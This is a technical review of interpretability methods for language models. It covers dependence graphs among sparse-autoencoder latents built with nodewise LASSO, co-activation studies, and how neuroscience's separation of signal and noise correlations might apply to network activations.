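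Some researchers have proposed that language models operate near criticality, citing abilities that appear abruptly with scale and large changes in behaviour after brief fine-tuning. This leads to three testable predictions. The distance over which activations are correlated should grow with a model's depth. Cascades of large activations should follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.5 just before new abilities appear. Fine-tuning during a critical period should need only a tenth to a hundredth as much reward signal as fine-tuning afterwards.

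Researchers have also estimated how quickly a small disturbance would fade in the Pythia models, using the derivatives of each layer's output with respect to its input. They found that many disturbances fade slowly and that a measure of memory peaks temporarily early in training, which they interpret as near-critical behaviour. Some of this persistence comes from the additive residual stream and not from training. The residual stream also complicates the test with cascades, because many models carry massive activations through most of their layers, and these would register as a cascade on every text, whether or not the model is near a transition.

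## Mapping dependence between sparse-autoencoder features

SAE latents have readable descriptions, so a statistical dependence between two of them is easier to interpret than one between two unlabeled neurons. Researchers usually present these dependences as a graph, with a node for each latent and an edge for each related pair. The simplest graphs show how often two latents are active together. In more ambitious graphs, researchers try to keep only the pairs whose relation isn't mediated by a third latent.

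### Three latents and a spurious edge

Suppose latent A is active on legal text, B on names of courts and C on Latin phrases. A is active on 1,000 of 10,000 tokens. B and C are each active on half of A's tokens and 1% of the rest, and they have no other connection. Each is therefore active on 590 tokens. If B and C were independent, they would overlap on about 35 tokens, but they overlap on about 251, and their correlation is 0.39.

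All of this correlation comes from A. Among the 1,000 legal tokens, B and C overlap on 250, exactly what chance predicts for two latents that are each on half the time. Among the other 9,000 they overlap on about one, which is also the chance figure. A regression gives the same result. With B as the only predictor of C, its coefficient is 0.39. With A added, the best prediction is

C = 0.01 + 0.49 A + 0 × B

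Counting co-activations alone would probably add the spurious edge. A common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of tokens on which both latents are active by the number on which at least one is. The similarity is 0.46 for A and B and 0.27 for B and C, so a cutoff of 0.25 would connect all three.

*High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, a statistics paper from 2006, turns the regression into a general method. Its starting point is that two normally distributed variables are independent given all the others exactly when their entry in the inverse of the covariance matrix is zero. Inverting the matrix is impractical with many variables and few samples, so the method instead regresses each variable on the rest. It uses the LASSO, a regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. For latent i, with activation xᵢ(t) on token t, it minimises

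(1/2n) Σₜ (xᵢ(t) − Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ(t))² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

over n tokens. The penalty λ sets small coefficients to exactly zero. If all the latents were standardised and the predictors were uncorrelated with one another, each coefficient would be the predictor's correlation with latent i, moved towards zero by λ. With λ = 0.1, a correlation of 0.4 would give a coefficient of 0.3, and a correlation of 0.06 would give none. Running one such regression per variable, or node, is known as nodewise LASSO. *Neural Dependencies Emerging from Learning Massive Categories* (2022) had already used the LASSO inside image classifiers, to find categories whose scores depend on those of a few others.

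### A dependence graph for Gemma 2 27B

A 2026 post, *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, applies nodewise LASSO to SAE latents. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run random text through the model and record the latents' activations in one layer.
2. Compute the correlation between each pair of latents and convert it to a z-score. Discard weak pairs with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives, and keep the strongest few candidates for each latent.
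3. Regress each latent on its candidates with the LASSO, trying a range of values for λ.
4. Keep an edge only if each latent's regression selects the other latent.
5. Repeat the whole procedure on 30 random samples. For each sample, also run it on a control in which every latent's activations have been shuffled separately.
6. Keep the edges that recur more often than the controls predict.

The screening in step 2 is there for practical reasons, because 131,000 latents form about 8.6 billion pairs. The largest run applied a public SAE with that many latents to layer 10 of Google's Gemma 2 27B, using web text from the FineWeb collection.

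| Samples in which an edge appears | Edges found | Edges expected from shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| At least 20 | 1,389 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 |

Most edges that appear in at least one of the 30 samples are noise, but only about 3.5% of those that appear in at least two should be false positives. The author inspected only the 302 edges found in all 30 samples, which connect 227 latents, less than 0.2% of the dictionary. The largest connected group has 98 latents. It contains clusters for names and for phrases of the form "the" plus a noun, as well as catch-all clusters that mix legal language, code and technical jargon. Several smaller groups correspond to points of grammar: possessive pronouns (nine latents), forms of "to be" with some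 descriptive context (nine), "which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb (seven), "has been" (five) and negations (five). The author set aside many tiny groups, mostly of near-duplicate latents.

The emphasis on grammar may come from the sample size. Each sample had 200 activations per latent, and an average latent is on for about 0.1% of tokens. If the tokens were chosen at random, such a latent would be off throughout about four samples in five, and it can't have an edge in a sample where it never varies. A latent would have to be on for about 2% of tokens for an even chance of being active in all 30 samples. Few latents except those for common grammatical patterns are active that often, so the strictest threshold probably selects for frequency as well as strong dependence.

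The tiny groups of duplicates are probably a side effect of the LASSO. If latent D has a near-copy D′, then D′ predicts D almost perfectly and the penalty removes every other predictor. The regression for a third latent E that depends on the same concept might still select D, but the regression for D won't select E, so the two-way rule deletes the edge and the duplicates stay connected only to each other. Near-duplicates can be common. In an SAE trained on the image model CLIP, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) found about 1,700 latents whose Jaccard similarity to their closest sibling in a hierarchy was above 0.5.

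*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, presents a later version of the method. Its screening is based on latents' supports, the sets of inputs on which they are active, instead of on correlation. It also compares two corpora, FineWeb and the biology corpus WMDP-bio, which comes from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The graphs were sparse, stable and modular, and many neighbourhoods linked latents with related meanings. Some of this organisation appeared in both corpora, and some was specific to one.

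Comparing the two corpora helps show where edges come from. The model and dictionary were the same for both, so an edge that reliably appears in only one corpus depends at least partly on the text. An edge that appears in both is more likely to come from the model, but it could also reflect a regularity of English, such as "has" preceding "been", which is found in both biology papers and web pages.

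### What the regressions and the shuffled control can't establish

The post lists several limitations, starting with the fact that SAE activations aren't normally distributed. Without normality, a zero coefficient doesn't guarantee independence, and a nonzero one doesn't guarantee a direct link. Suppose A has an activation of 0 on 90% of tokens, 1 on 5% and 2 on 5%. B and C are each on for 80% of the tokens where A is 2, independently of each other, and off for all other tokens. Once we know A, knowing B doesn't help predict C. But an unpenalized linear regression of C on A and B gives B a coefficient of 0.44, because a straight line can't represent a response that begins only when A reaches 2.

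Logistic regression is more suitable for on/off data. *Learning to Generate Networks* (2014) uses a penalised version for this reason, and the pseudolikelihood fit of a pairwise maximum-entropy model also uses logistic regressions. Logistic regression would not fix this example if A were reduced to on or off, because the difference between 1 and 2 would be lost. Giving each level of A its own coefficient would fix it.

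The screening step also limits the graph, because the regressions can only remove candidates already selected by correlation. The author therefore describes the result as a refinement of the correlations. A latent that matters only in combination with another may be uncorrelated with its target, and the screen would then drop it before the regression.

Stability across the 30 samples does not rule out bias from the text or the dictionary, because all the samples share both. The paper therefore distinguishes stability from faithfulness to the network's features. The shuffled control is also a weak test of whether links are direct. Shuffling each latent separately destroys every dependence, including the indirect one between B and C in the legal example. If the regression failed to remove that spurious edge, the edge would beat the control as easily as a real one. A better control would shuffle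 B only among tokens with the same value of A, which keeps B's relation to A and removes any direct relation to C.

The dictionary can also hide relations that the network represents. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes absorption, in which an SAE that should learn "animal" and "dog" instead learns "dog" and "animal except dog", because this keeps fewer latents active. The two latents are never active together. If each is on for 1% of tokens, their correlation is −0.01, so a screen for strong correlations would discard the pair and leave no edge between dogs and animals in the graph. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* traces such behaviour to conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy, so more text won't remove it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes that correlated concepts also distort the latents. A graph of latents therefore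 reflects both the network and the SAE's training objective.

### What simpler co-activation studies found

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often pairs of SAE latents were active on the same token in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. For layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, they used seven SAEs with 768 to 49,152 latents and compared each pair's co-occurrence rate with the product of the two latents' individual rates. Many pairs co-occurred much less often than expected by chance, and some more often. They then built a graph from Jaccard similarities and raised the similarity cutoff until no connected cluster had more than 200 latents, which left most latents unconnected to any other. In Gemma, they had to ignore special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text, because so many latents were active on it together.

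Their clearest case for studying latents jointly comes from layer 0 of GPT-2 Small. One cluster has a latent for each day of the week and an eighth latent connected to all of them. The eighth is active together with a day's own latent when the token has no leading space, as in "Friday" at the start of a line. Judged only by its most active examples, it looks like a second latent for Tuesday, but a simple count was enough to correct that mistake.

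In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one cluster contains latents for "one of", "some of" and "all of". Phrases such as "most of" activate the last two together, and the quantity expressed rises as the balance of activation shifts from "some of" towards "all of". The meaning of the combination is predictable from the separate descriptions of the latents. Clarke et al. therefore conclude that most latents remain interpretable individually.

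They also suggest that co-occurrence can indicate ambiguity. In GPT-2 Small, different latents respond to "how" in a question ("How did you guys meet?") and "how" of degree ("how difficult this issue is"). In texts that lie between these two uses on a map of the cluster, they found activation split among several latents. But the map was computed from those activations, so points in the middle were bound to be mixtures. The evidence for ambiguity is that some of these texts, such as "how I train you", are also hard for a reader to classify. A proper test would need sentences that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear beforehand.

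Clusters became smaller and rarer as the dictionaries grew. This may be partly because the procedure chose a new cutoff for each SAE, but Clarke and colleagues offer another plausible explanation. A small dictionary might represent a red circle with one latent for "red" and another for "circle", while a larger one has room for a "red circle" latent. In that case, the two latents co-occur because the dictionary is small, and their co-occurrence needn't reflect how the network combines the two concepts.

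Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped latents much more coarsely in *The Geometry of Concepts*. They ran 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large text collection, through Gemma 2 2B and applied an SAE with 16,000 latents to layer 12. They counted two latents as co-occurring if both were active anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. They then scored each pair with the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation applied to on/off data, and used the scores to divide the latents into a few "lobes". With two lobes, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

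They then tested whether latents in the same lobe also have similar decoder directions. Lobes based on co-occurrence matched clusters based on cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two directions) 954 standard deviations better than they matched randomly permuted clusters. A classifier could also predict a latent's lobe from its direction, with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. These figures show that co-occurrence and direction are related. They are a poor measure of how close the match is, however, because with 16,000 latents even a modest relationship would be many standard deviations from zero.

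This appears to conflict with the dependence graph for Gemma 2 27B, in which edge strength was only weakly related to cosine similarity, but the two studies measure different things. A block of 256 tokens mostly reflects a document's subject, and latents for code may share a broad region of activation space without any two pointing in nearly the same direction. The LASSO graph describes single tokens and is meant to exclude whatever a shared subject can explain.

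### Evidence beyond cosine similarity and correlation

The LASSO graphs contain information that decoder directions lack, but so do simple co-occurrence counts. In layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, Clarke and his co-authors found that the latents for "two" and higher number words co-occur, while the latent for "one" rarely activates with them even though it points in a similar direction. The LASSO graphs' weak relationship with cosine similarity is therefore not a reason to prefer nodewise LASSO to counting co-occurrences.

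The comparison with raw correlation matters more, because the method is meant to improve on it. The ICML paper reports that correlations don't explain its graphs well. But a regression that controls for other latents is designed to produce a different graph from raw correlation, and the graphs will also differ when noise determines which of several similar predictors the LASSO keeps. To show that the regression graph is better, a researcher could give each method the same number of edges and compare how well they predict activations on new text. Earlier results give reason for caution. Mutual information did better than fitted couplings in Xu's study of attention heads, and conditional co-activation did about as well as them in the test on SAE latents by Bhalla and colleagues.

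Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, estimated how many relations between latents survive stricter checks. They looked for relations between specific latents and broader "parents" in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, and put a sample of them through three checks. The relation had to predict activations on new text, the specific latent had to improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieved, and a language model that wasn't told which method had produced the relation had to rate it as meaningful. In a graph built on an ordinary SAE after training, 40.6% of the sampled relations passed all three checks, compared with 69.6% when the graph also guided the SAE's training.

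Two latents can be mistaken for parent and child just because their activations overlap. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives an example of a latent that is active only where its supposed parent is weakly active, on text unrelated to the parent's concept.

Shen and colleagues also found a latent that depends on three parents together. It is active on references to the appellant in a lawsuit, and its parents respond to the language of appeals, to forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", and to terms for the parties in litigation. All three parents were active together on 448 of about 4.9 million tokens, and the latent was active on 442 of those. It was active on at most 38% of the tokens that activated any given parent. A pairwise graph could connect the latent to each parent but would not show this joint dependence.

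The edges would have to predict something about how the network computes to count as the network's own organisation. Latents in the same layer, like neurons in the same MLP layer, can't influence one another. An edge between them can reflect earlier layers that produce both, later layers that use both, or merely text in which both concepts occur. Comparison with a randomly initialised network would help to identify the last of these. Edges between layers are more promising because earlier activations feed into later ones. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) presents such a graph for GPT-2 Small, with about 300,000 latents and 6 billion possible edges, but these edges were also based on similarity.

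Interventions offer more direct evidence. Researchers reported at ACL 2026, a conference on language processing, that switching off or amplifying modules of co-active latents changed a model's answers predictably. This shows that the modules contain latents that affect the answers, but it doesn't by itself show that the grouping matters, because switching off several latents for the same concept would have a predictable effect even if each acted alone.

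Testing the edges would require interventions on pairs of latents. Suppose switching off one latent lowers the score of the correct answer by 1, switching off another also lowers it by 1, and switching off both lowers it by 3. The extra 1 is an interaction, which means the later layers don't process the two latents independently. A researcher could compare this interaction in pairs with and without an edge, matched for how often the latents are active, their raw correlation and their cosine similarity. If connected pairs interacted more, and the result held for a second dictionary trained on the same layer, the edges would capture something about the network that correlation and cosine similarity do not.

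## Separating signal from noise correlations

Two units can vary together because they respond to similar inputs, or because something makes them fluctuate together while the input stays the same. Neuroscientists present each stimulus many times to measure these effects separately. The studies of language models covered so far mostly ran each text once, so their correlations reflect only differences between inputs.

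### Averages and fluctuations

The activation of unit i on repeat t of stimulus s is an average plus a fluctuation:

rᵢ(s, t) = fᵢ(s) + εᵢ(s, t)

Here fᵢ(s) is the unit's average over all repeats of s. The signal correlation of two units is the correlation of their averages across stimuli, and the noise correlation is the correlation of their fluctuations. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* computes the noise correlation in a typical way. It subtracts each condition's average from every trial in that condition, pools what remains over all conditions, and correlates the results between the two units.

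Take two units, two stimuli and two repeats of each:

| | A, repeat 1 | A, repeat 2 | B, repeat 1 | B, repeat 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Unit 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

Unit 1 averages 2 for A and 6 for B, and unit 2 averages 3 and 7. The averages rise together, so the signal correlation is 1 (with two stimuli it can only be 1 or −1). But whenever unit 1 is above its average for a stimulus, unit 2 is below its own, so the noise correlation is −1. Correlating all four columns, ignoring which are repeats of the same stimulus, gives 0.6. The averages contribute 4 to the covariance and the fluctuations contribute −1, for a total of 3. Each unit has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, so the correlation is 3/5.

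Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, define noise operationally as whatever differs between presentations of an identical stimulus, which can include entirely deterministic activity unrelated to the stimulus. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis* keeps the traditional term "noise correlations" but warns that it can mislead, because these correlations may reflect interesting neural effects.

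### What correlated noise does to a readout

Suppose a readout has to estimate a quantity θ, such as the angle of a line, from a population's activity. Let f′ be the vector of slopes, which gives the change in each unit's average per unit change in θ, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the fluctuations. The linear Fisher information is

I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′

Linear Fisher information is the inverse of the variance of the best unbiased linear estimate of θ near a particular value (Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues, 2015, *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations*). An information of 4 therefore means the best such estimate has a standard error of 0.5.

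Consider two units with slope 1, variance 1 and noise correlation c. The best readout adds them. Their sum changes by 2 for each unit of θ and has a noise variance of 2 + 2c, so

I = 2² / (2 + 2c) = 2 / (1 + c)

This is 2 at c = 0, 1.33 at c = 0.5 and 4 at c = −0.5. Positive correlation lowers the information because adding the units does not average out the noise they share. If the slopes are 1 and −1, the best readout subtracts one unit from the other, and the information becomes 2/(1 − c), which is 4 at c = 0.5 and 1.33 at c = −0.5.

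If N units have equal slopes and every pair has the same correlation c, together they carry N / (1 + (N − 1)c) times as much information as one unit. At c = 0.1, which Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke call typical of cortical and retinal neurons, 100 units carry about 9 times as much as one unit, and 1,000 units carry about 10 times as much. If the 1,000 units were independent, they would carry 1,000 times as much. Early work relied on models like this one, and many researchers concluded that noise correlations are harmful.

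The conclusion depends on the equal slopes. If half of the 1,000 units have slope 1 and half have slope −1, a correlation of 0.1 between all pairs raises the information to 1,111, because a readout that subtracts one half from the other cancels the shared noise. Noise limits a large population when it looks like a change in θ, with a covariance proportional to f′f′ᵀ. Neuroscientists call this part of the covariance differential, or information-limiting, correlations. If the noise correlation in the mixed population is 0.01 for pairs with the same slope and −0.01 for pairs with opposite slopes, the information is only 91. These correlations average almost zero and are a tenth the size of those in the harmless case, so the average noise correlation of a layer is a poor guide to how well a readout can do.

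### When strong correlations help

In *The sign rule and beyond*, Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2013) proved that noise correlations always increase linear Fisher information if every pair of neurons has noise and signal correlations of opposite sign. Noise correlations with the same sign as the signal correlations are certain to reduce information only when they are weak. Information is a convex function of the noise correlations, so as same-sign correlations grow, it can fall to a minimum and then rise.

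Two units with slopes 1 and 0.5 show this. Their information is

I = (1.25 − c) / (1 − c²)

The linear Fisher information about θ falls from 1.25 at noise correlation c = 0 to 1.00 at c = 0.5, then returns to 1.25 at c = 0.8 and reaches 1.84 at c = 0.9. It rises at high c because the two units have different slopes, so the difference between their responses depends on θ, and a strong correlation removes most of the noise from that difference. If the slopes were equal, the difference would not depend on θ, and positive correlation would never increase the information.

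Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding*, extend the argument to the mutual information between a stimulus and the response. They find that positive noise correlations between similarly tuned neurons become beneficial above a threshold, which is roughly proportional to the signal correlation and falls as the neurons become more reliable. They tested this on rat retinal cells shown three films, and neighbouring cells had positive noise correlations in all three. These noise correlations were generally harmful for a flickering checkerboard, where signal correlations were large, and beneficial for moving disks, where the two correlations were about equally strong. For drifting gratings, the effect depended on the sign of each pair's signal correlation. In larger populations, they predict that noise correlations improve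 the encoding of fine detail but worsen that of broad features, which the population already encodes well.

Whether correlations appear to help or harm coding can depend on the measure of information. When Mahuas and colleagues strengthened information-limiting correlations in a two-neuron model, the Fisher information fell but the mutual information rose. Fisher information considers only small changes in the stimulus, while mutual information covers the whole range. The effect also depends on the next stage of processing. *Theory of enhanced-by-coincidence neural information transmission* (2025) models a neuron that integrates its inputs only briefly. If the inputs fire rarely, stronger information-limiting correlations help this neuron distinguish two stimuli, because it extracts more information even though the population contains less.

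### What can stand in for a repeated trial

These methods are difficult to apply directly to a language model because a forward pass without sampling gives the same activations each time an input is repeated. The noise covariance Σ is therefore zero and has no inverse.

In practice, repeated passes can differ slightly because of rounding. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) ran the same prompts through three language models while changing only how many prompts the hardware processed at once. With 32-bit numbers, at least 99.9% of prompt activation vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were identical to the last bit. With the 16-bit format bfloat16, vectors typically moved by about 1% of their length. These passes are repeated trials, but a Fisher information based on them would mostly reflect the number format. The changes were about eight times smaller in another 16-bit format,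 float16, which would make the information about 64 times larger for the same network. The changes altered only 0.076% of the labels assigned by classifiers trained on prompt activations.

Researchers therefore need another source of variation, and each one measures something different:

| Substitute | What stays fixed | What the fluctuations reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout or injected noise | The text | How the network spreads a disturbance chosen by the researcher |
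| Paraphrases | The request | The effect of wording |
| Different contexts | One word or fact | Topic, grammar and the rest of the passage |
| Sampled continuations | The prompt | The model's random choices of tokens, and its processing of them |

Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero, and injected noise adds a random number to each. If a researcher adds independent noise of equal size to three units, and one later unit sums the first two while another sums the last two, the later units have a noise correlation of 0.5 because they share one of their two inputs. The injected noise is independent, so this correlation comes from the weights. For small noise, the researcher can calculate the later units' noise covariance without repeated runs. It is approximately JDJᵀ, where D is the covariance of the injected noise and J contains the derivatives of the later units with respect to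 the earlier ones.

The result still depends on the researcher's choice of D. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) treats deterministic networks as noisy by assuming Gaussian noise on the representation itself. If that noise is independent and equal across units, the Fisher information is the squared length of f′ divided by the noise variance, and there are no noise correlations to study. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) concludes that when additive noise is independent and identically distributed across units, the shape of its distribution changes the Fisher information only by a constant factor.

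Injected noise can also act as an input. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations for one of two sentences in a prompt and asked eight models which sentence it was. With a strong enough disturbance, all eight reached about 80% accuracy or more, and most were perfect. Over a range of strengths, models could detect the disturbance and still answer simple questions about the sentences almost perfectly. An analysis of noise correlations should probably use noise weaker than this range, which in Llama 3.1 8B began just above a noise standard deviation of 0.003 or a dropout rate of 6%.

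Variation in a model's responses across paraphrases is unmodelled signal, because the wording is part of the input and the model may respond to it systematically. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes five phrasings of one counting instruction given to Llama-3.2-3B. The correct answer was 10, but one phrasing produced 14, two produced 8 and two produced 10. Averaging over the five phrasings and treating the remaining variation as noise would hide the effect of wording.

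The problem may be smaller in later layers. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) fits transformations that describe how a prompt changes a model's activations. Transformations fitted to paraphrases worked nearly as well on the original wording in most layers, but not the earliest. In LLaVA, a model that takes images and text, this held mainly in the deeper layers.

Variation in the surrounding context is unmodelled signal to an even greater degree. If a researcher records a network's activations for the word "bank" in 500 passages, the variation around the average activation includes the difference between the river and finance senses. Correlations in this variation may be worth studying, but they are signal correlations for variables the researcher has not labelled.

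Sampled continuations come closest to a neuroscientist's repeated trial, because the prompt is identical and the variation arises in the model's ordinary use. The match is imperfect because activations are the same in every repeat until the end of the prompt, and differ only after the model has drawn different tokens and is therefore processing different texts. In Khatri's results, 0.12–0.15% of classifier verdicts during text generation differed between two runs when the tokens matched, compared with 12.9% when the tokens had diverged. Appending the same short question to every continuation and recording the activations there is a partial remedy, since at least the current token is then the same.

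The amount of variation also depends partly on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) reports 126 runs per cue word in a word-association task, all at a temperature of 0.7. The average number of different associations per cue ranged from 14 to 32, depending on the model. A comparison of noise covariances between models would include this difference in variety.

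Networks that process physical measurements avoid the problem because their noise comes from the instrument, so researchers don't have to invent it. Weimar, Rachbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Fisher Information Flow in Artificial Neural Networks*, photographed an object at different positions in light so dim that camera noise dominated the images, and trained a network to estimate the position. They measured the linear Fisher information about position in each layer. This measure is zero when position changes only the variance of the activations, so they first expanded the activations with random nonlinear functions until the estimate levelled off. In a network without skip connections, Fisher information can't increase from one layer to the next. A well-trained network preserved it despite large reductions in the number of units, but longer training caused overfitting, which lost information.

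### Comparing networks by their means and their noise

Most ways of comparing two networks use one activation vector per input. Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Representational Dissimilarity Metric Spaces for Stochastic Neural Networks*, compare a cloud of responses per input instead. Their stochastic shape metrics extend an earlier method for noiseless networks, which rotates one network's activations to match the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. In the main version, each cloud is summarised by a mean μ and a covariance Σ, and the squared distance between two clouds is

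α ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + (2 − α) min ‖Σ₁^½ − Σ₂^½ U‖²

where the minimum is over rotations U. The metric averages this over inputs and then finds the rotation of the whole activation space that makes the average smallest. At α = 2 only the means count, and at α = 0 only the covariances. For a single unit with the same mean in both networks but standard deviations of 1 and 3, the squared distance is 0 at α = 2, 4 at α = 1 and 8 at α = 0.

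Duong and colleagues first built 99 artificial networks with identical means and different noise. Standard comparisons could not distinguish the networks, but the metric with α = 1 recovered how their noise varied in size and correlation. The team then compared recordings from the visual cortex of 31 mice. The animals differed more in their noise covariance than in their mean responses for simple striped gratings, but more in their means for natural scenes.

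The next test used 1,800 variational autoencoders (VAEs), artificial networks that encode each image as a distribution with a mean and a covariance and then sample from it. Trained VAEs differed from one another mostly in their means, like the mice viewing natural scenes, while untrained VAEs differed mostly in their covariances, like the mice viewing gratings. Duong and colleagues suggest that the ratio of the two distances could indicate how complex a representation is.

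Another explanation is that if a network barely distinguishes its inputs, its mean responses all lie close together, so two such networks can't differ much in their means. This would apply to untrained VAEs, and perhaps to six gratings compared with 119 natural scenes. A standard VAE also gives each unit independent noise, so the covariance differences would reflect how noisy each unit is for each image rather than noise correlations. Still, metrics that included the noise often predicted a VAE's training objective and regularisation strength better than metrics that used only the means.

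The last test used 339 deterministic image classifiers, with noise added to the images to make the networks' responses stochastic. Distances based on means arranged the networks differently from distances based on covariances, and both arrangements changed with the amount of noise.

### Noise and robustness to small changes in the input

An adversarial attack slightly changes an image or sound to make a network misclassify it. Noise inside the network can protect against such attacks, and Dapello, Feather and colleagues studied how in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021). They made 50 attacked versions of each of 100 images and tracked each image's cloud of activations through several networks. The clouds stayed narrow in networks trained on attacked images. They widened in networks with a noisy first stage modelled on monkey visual cortex,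 but the activations for an attacked image stayed largely within the cloud that noise already produced for the clean image.

The drawback of this protection is that larger clouds also overlap with those of other images. In a speech-recognition network, an intermediate amount of noise gave the best protection. Noise during training helped even when the researchers switched it off for testing, and leaving it on helped more. These experiments concern the amount of noise and the overlap it produces, and do not show whether correlations in the noise matter.

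Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested that on a small classifier of clothing pictures in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*. They measured how one layer's activations shifted when they modified the input images, added Gaussian noise with the covariance of those shifts to that layer, and retrained the later layers on unmodified images. They compared this with noise that kept each unit's variance but removed the correlations, and with noise of equal variance in every unit. Under one strong attack, with the noise in the second layer, accuracy was 54% with correlated noise, 37% with uncorrelated noise and 26% with equal-variance noise. For blurred images, it was 64% with correlated noise and about 30% with either of the other kinds or no noise.

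Correlated and uncorrelated noise have matching variances, so the gap between their results shows the effect of the correlations. The gap also fits the theory, because the correlated noise is largest in directions that the classifier should ignore. But when the noise was in the first layer, uncorrelated noise did better against the same attack, with 56% compared with 49%. Noise derived from one attack helped against others, but noise derived from one kind of everyday modification, such as blur, rarely helped with another. In the blur test, the covariance in effect gave the network information in advance about what blur does, so training directly on blurred images would be the natural comparison.

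### The little that exists on language models

Work on language models has so far used parts of this method, but nobody seems to have fully separated signal from noise correlations in a trained language model's activations yet. The closest work is *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026), which splits each product that a network adds up in a dot product into a signal term and a noise term caused by 4-bit rounding. The average correlation between signal terms was about 0.0001 in a standard GPT model and 0.0013 in nGPT, a variant that normalises its vectors. Noise correlations were about 0.000001 in both. In a sum of 1,000 terms of equal variance, a correlation of 0.0013 multiplies the variance of the sum by 2.3, while the noise is barely affected, so the signal in nGPT stands out more from the rounding noise. The calculation is the same as for the population of 1,000 units, except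 that the "units" are terms in a sum and there are no repeated stimuli.

Another line of work uses sampled answers to detect hallucinations, which are confident but false statements. *INSIDE* (2024) introduced EigenScore, the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance of a model's internal states across several answers to one question. A high score means the states are spread out, which suggests the model is guessing. Later studies compute it differently. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses the last token of each of ten answers, and *OpenHalDet* (2026) averages over each answer's tokens.

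EigenScore measures the size of the noise but captures almost nothing of its structure. Ten answers can spread along at most nine directions, and the correlation between two units estimated from them would have a standard error of about 0.3. The score also does not compare the noise with the slopes f′, which determine whether the noise harms a readout.

### A workable protocol

The researcher first chooses a source of variation, a quantity, and two nearby values of that quantity, such as temperatures of 20 and 22 degrees stated in prompts. If the values are too close together, the estimated slopes are mostly noise, and if they are too far apart, the average activations may not change linearly between them. If the variation comes from sampling continuations, each continuation counts as one trial, however many tokens it has. The error bounds in *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), a paper on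 a method for comparing representations, allow any noise correlation within a trial but require independent trials.

The number of repeats depends on the goal. Two per input are enough to estimate the signal covariance, as Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) note in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*. Multiplying activations from one repeat by those from the other makes independent fluctuations average out over many inputs. Fisher information needs far more, because it requires the inverse of Σ. With T repeats of each stimulus, N units and an interval Δθ, Kanitscheider and colleagues correct the naive estimate as follows:

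I = naive × (2T − N − 3)/(2T − 2) − 2N/(T Δθ²)

The correction is large. With 1,000 units and 1,000 repeats of each of two prompts that the network represents identically, the naive estimate for Δθ = 1 is about 4, which corresponds to a linear readout telling them apart 84% of the time. The corrected estimate averages zero. It works only if T exceeds (N + 5)/2 and becomes reliable when T is at least as large as N. In simulations with 50 neurons and 250 repeats, its typical error was 11%, compared with 24% for a decoder tested on held-out trials. The decoder needed 1,000 repeats to do as well. A full layer of 4,096 units would need thousands of continuations per prompt, so a random subset of 100 or 200 units is more practical.

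Shuffling the repeats of each stimulus separately for every unit removes the noise correlations but preserves each unit's averages and variances, and therefore the signal correlations. Shuffled data also show how large a noise correlation must be to stand out from chance. In *Relating the Structure of Noise Correlations in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, the variance of the shuffled correlations was one divided by the total number of trials. With 20 prompts and 100 repeats of each, the standard deviation would be about 0.022.

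The final step compares three quantities. Here are their values for the two units with slopes 1 and 0.5 and a noise correlation of 0.9:

| Quantity | Decoder fitted to | Decoder tested on | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Original data | Original data | 1.84 |
| I_shuffle | Shuffled data | Shuffled data | 1.25 |
| I_diag | Shuffled data | Original data | 0.73 |

The correlations help a decoder that accounts for them and hurt one that ignores them. The results are harder to interpret when a decoder is fitted on the original data and tested on shuffled data. *Reconstruction of natural images from responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* points out that shuffling can remove harmful noise and also break structure the decoder relies on.

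Plotting the information against the number of units is also useful, because a curve that levels off suggests information-limiting correlations. Estimates for successive population sizes share most of their data, so their errors are correlated. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* instead fits the increase in information from each added neuron, because these increases are uncorrelated.

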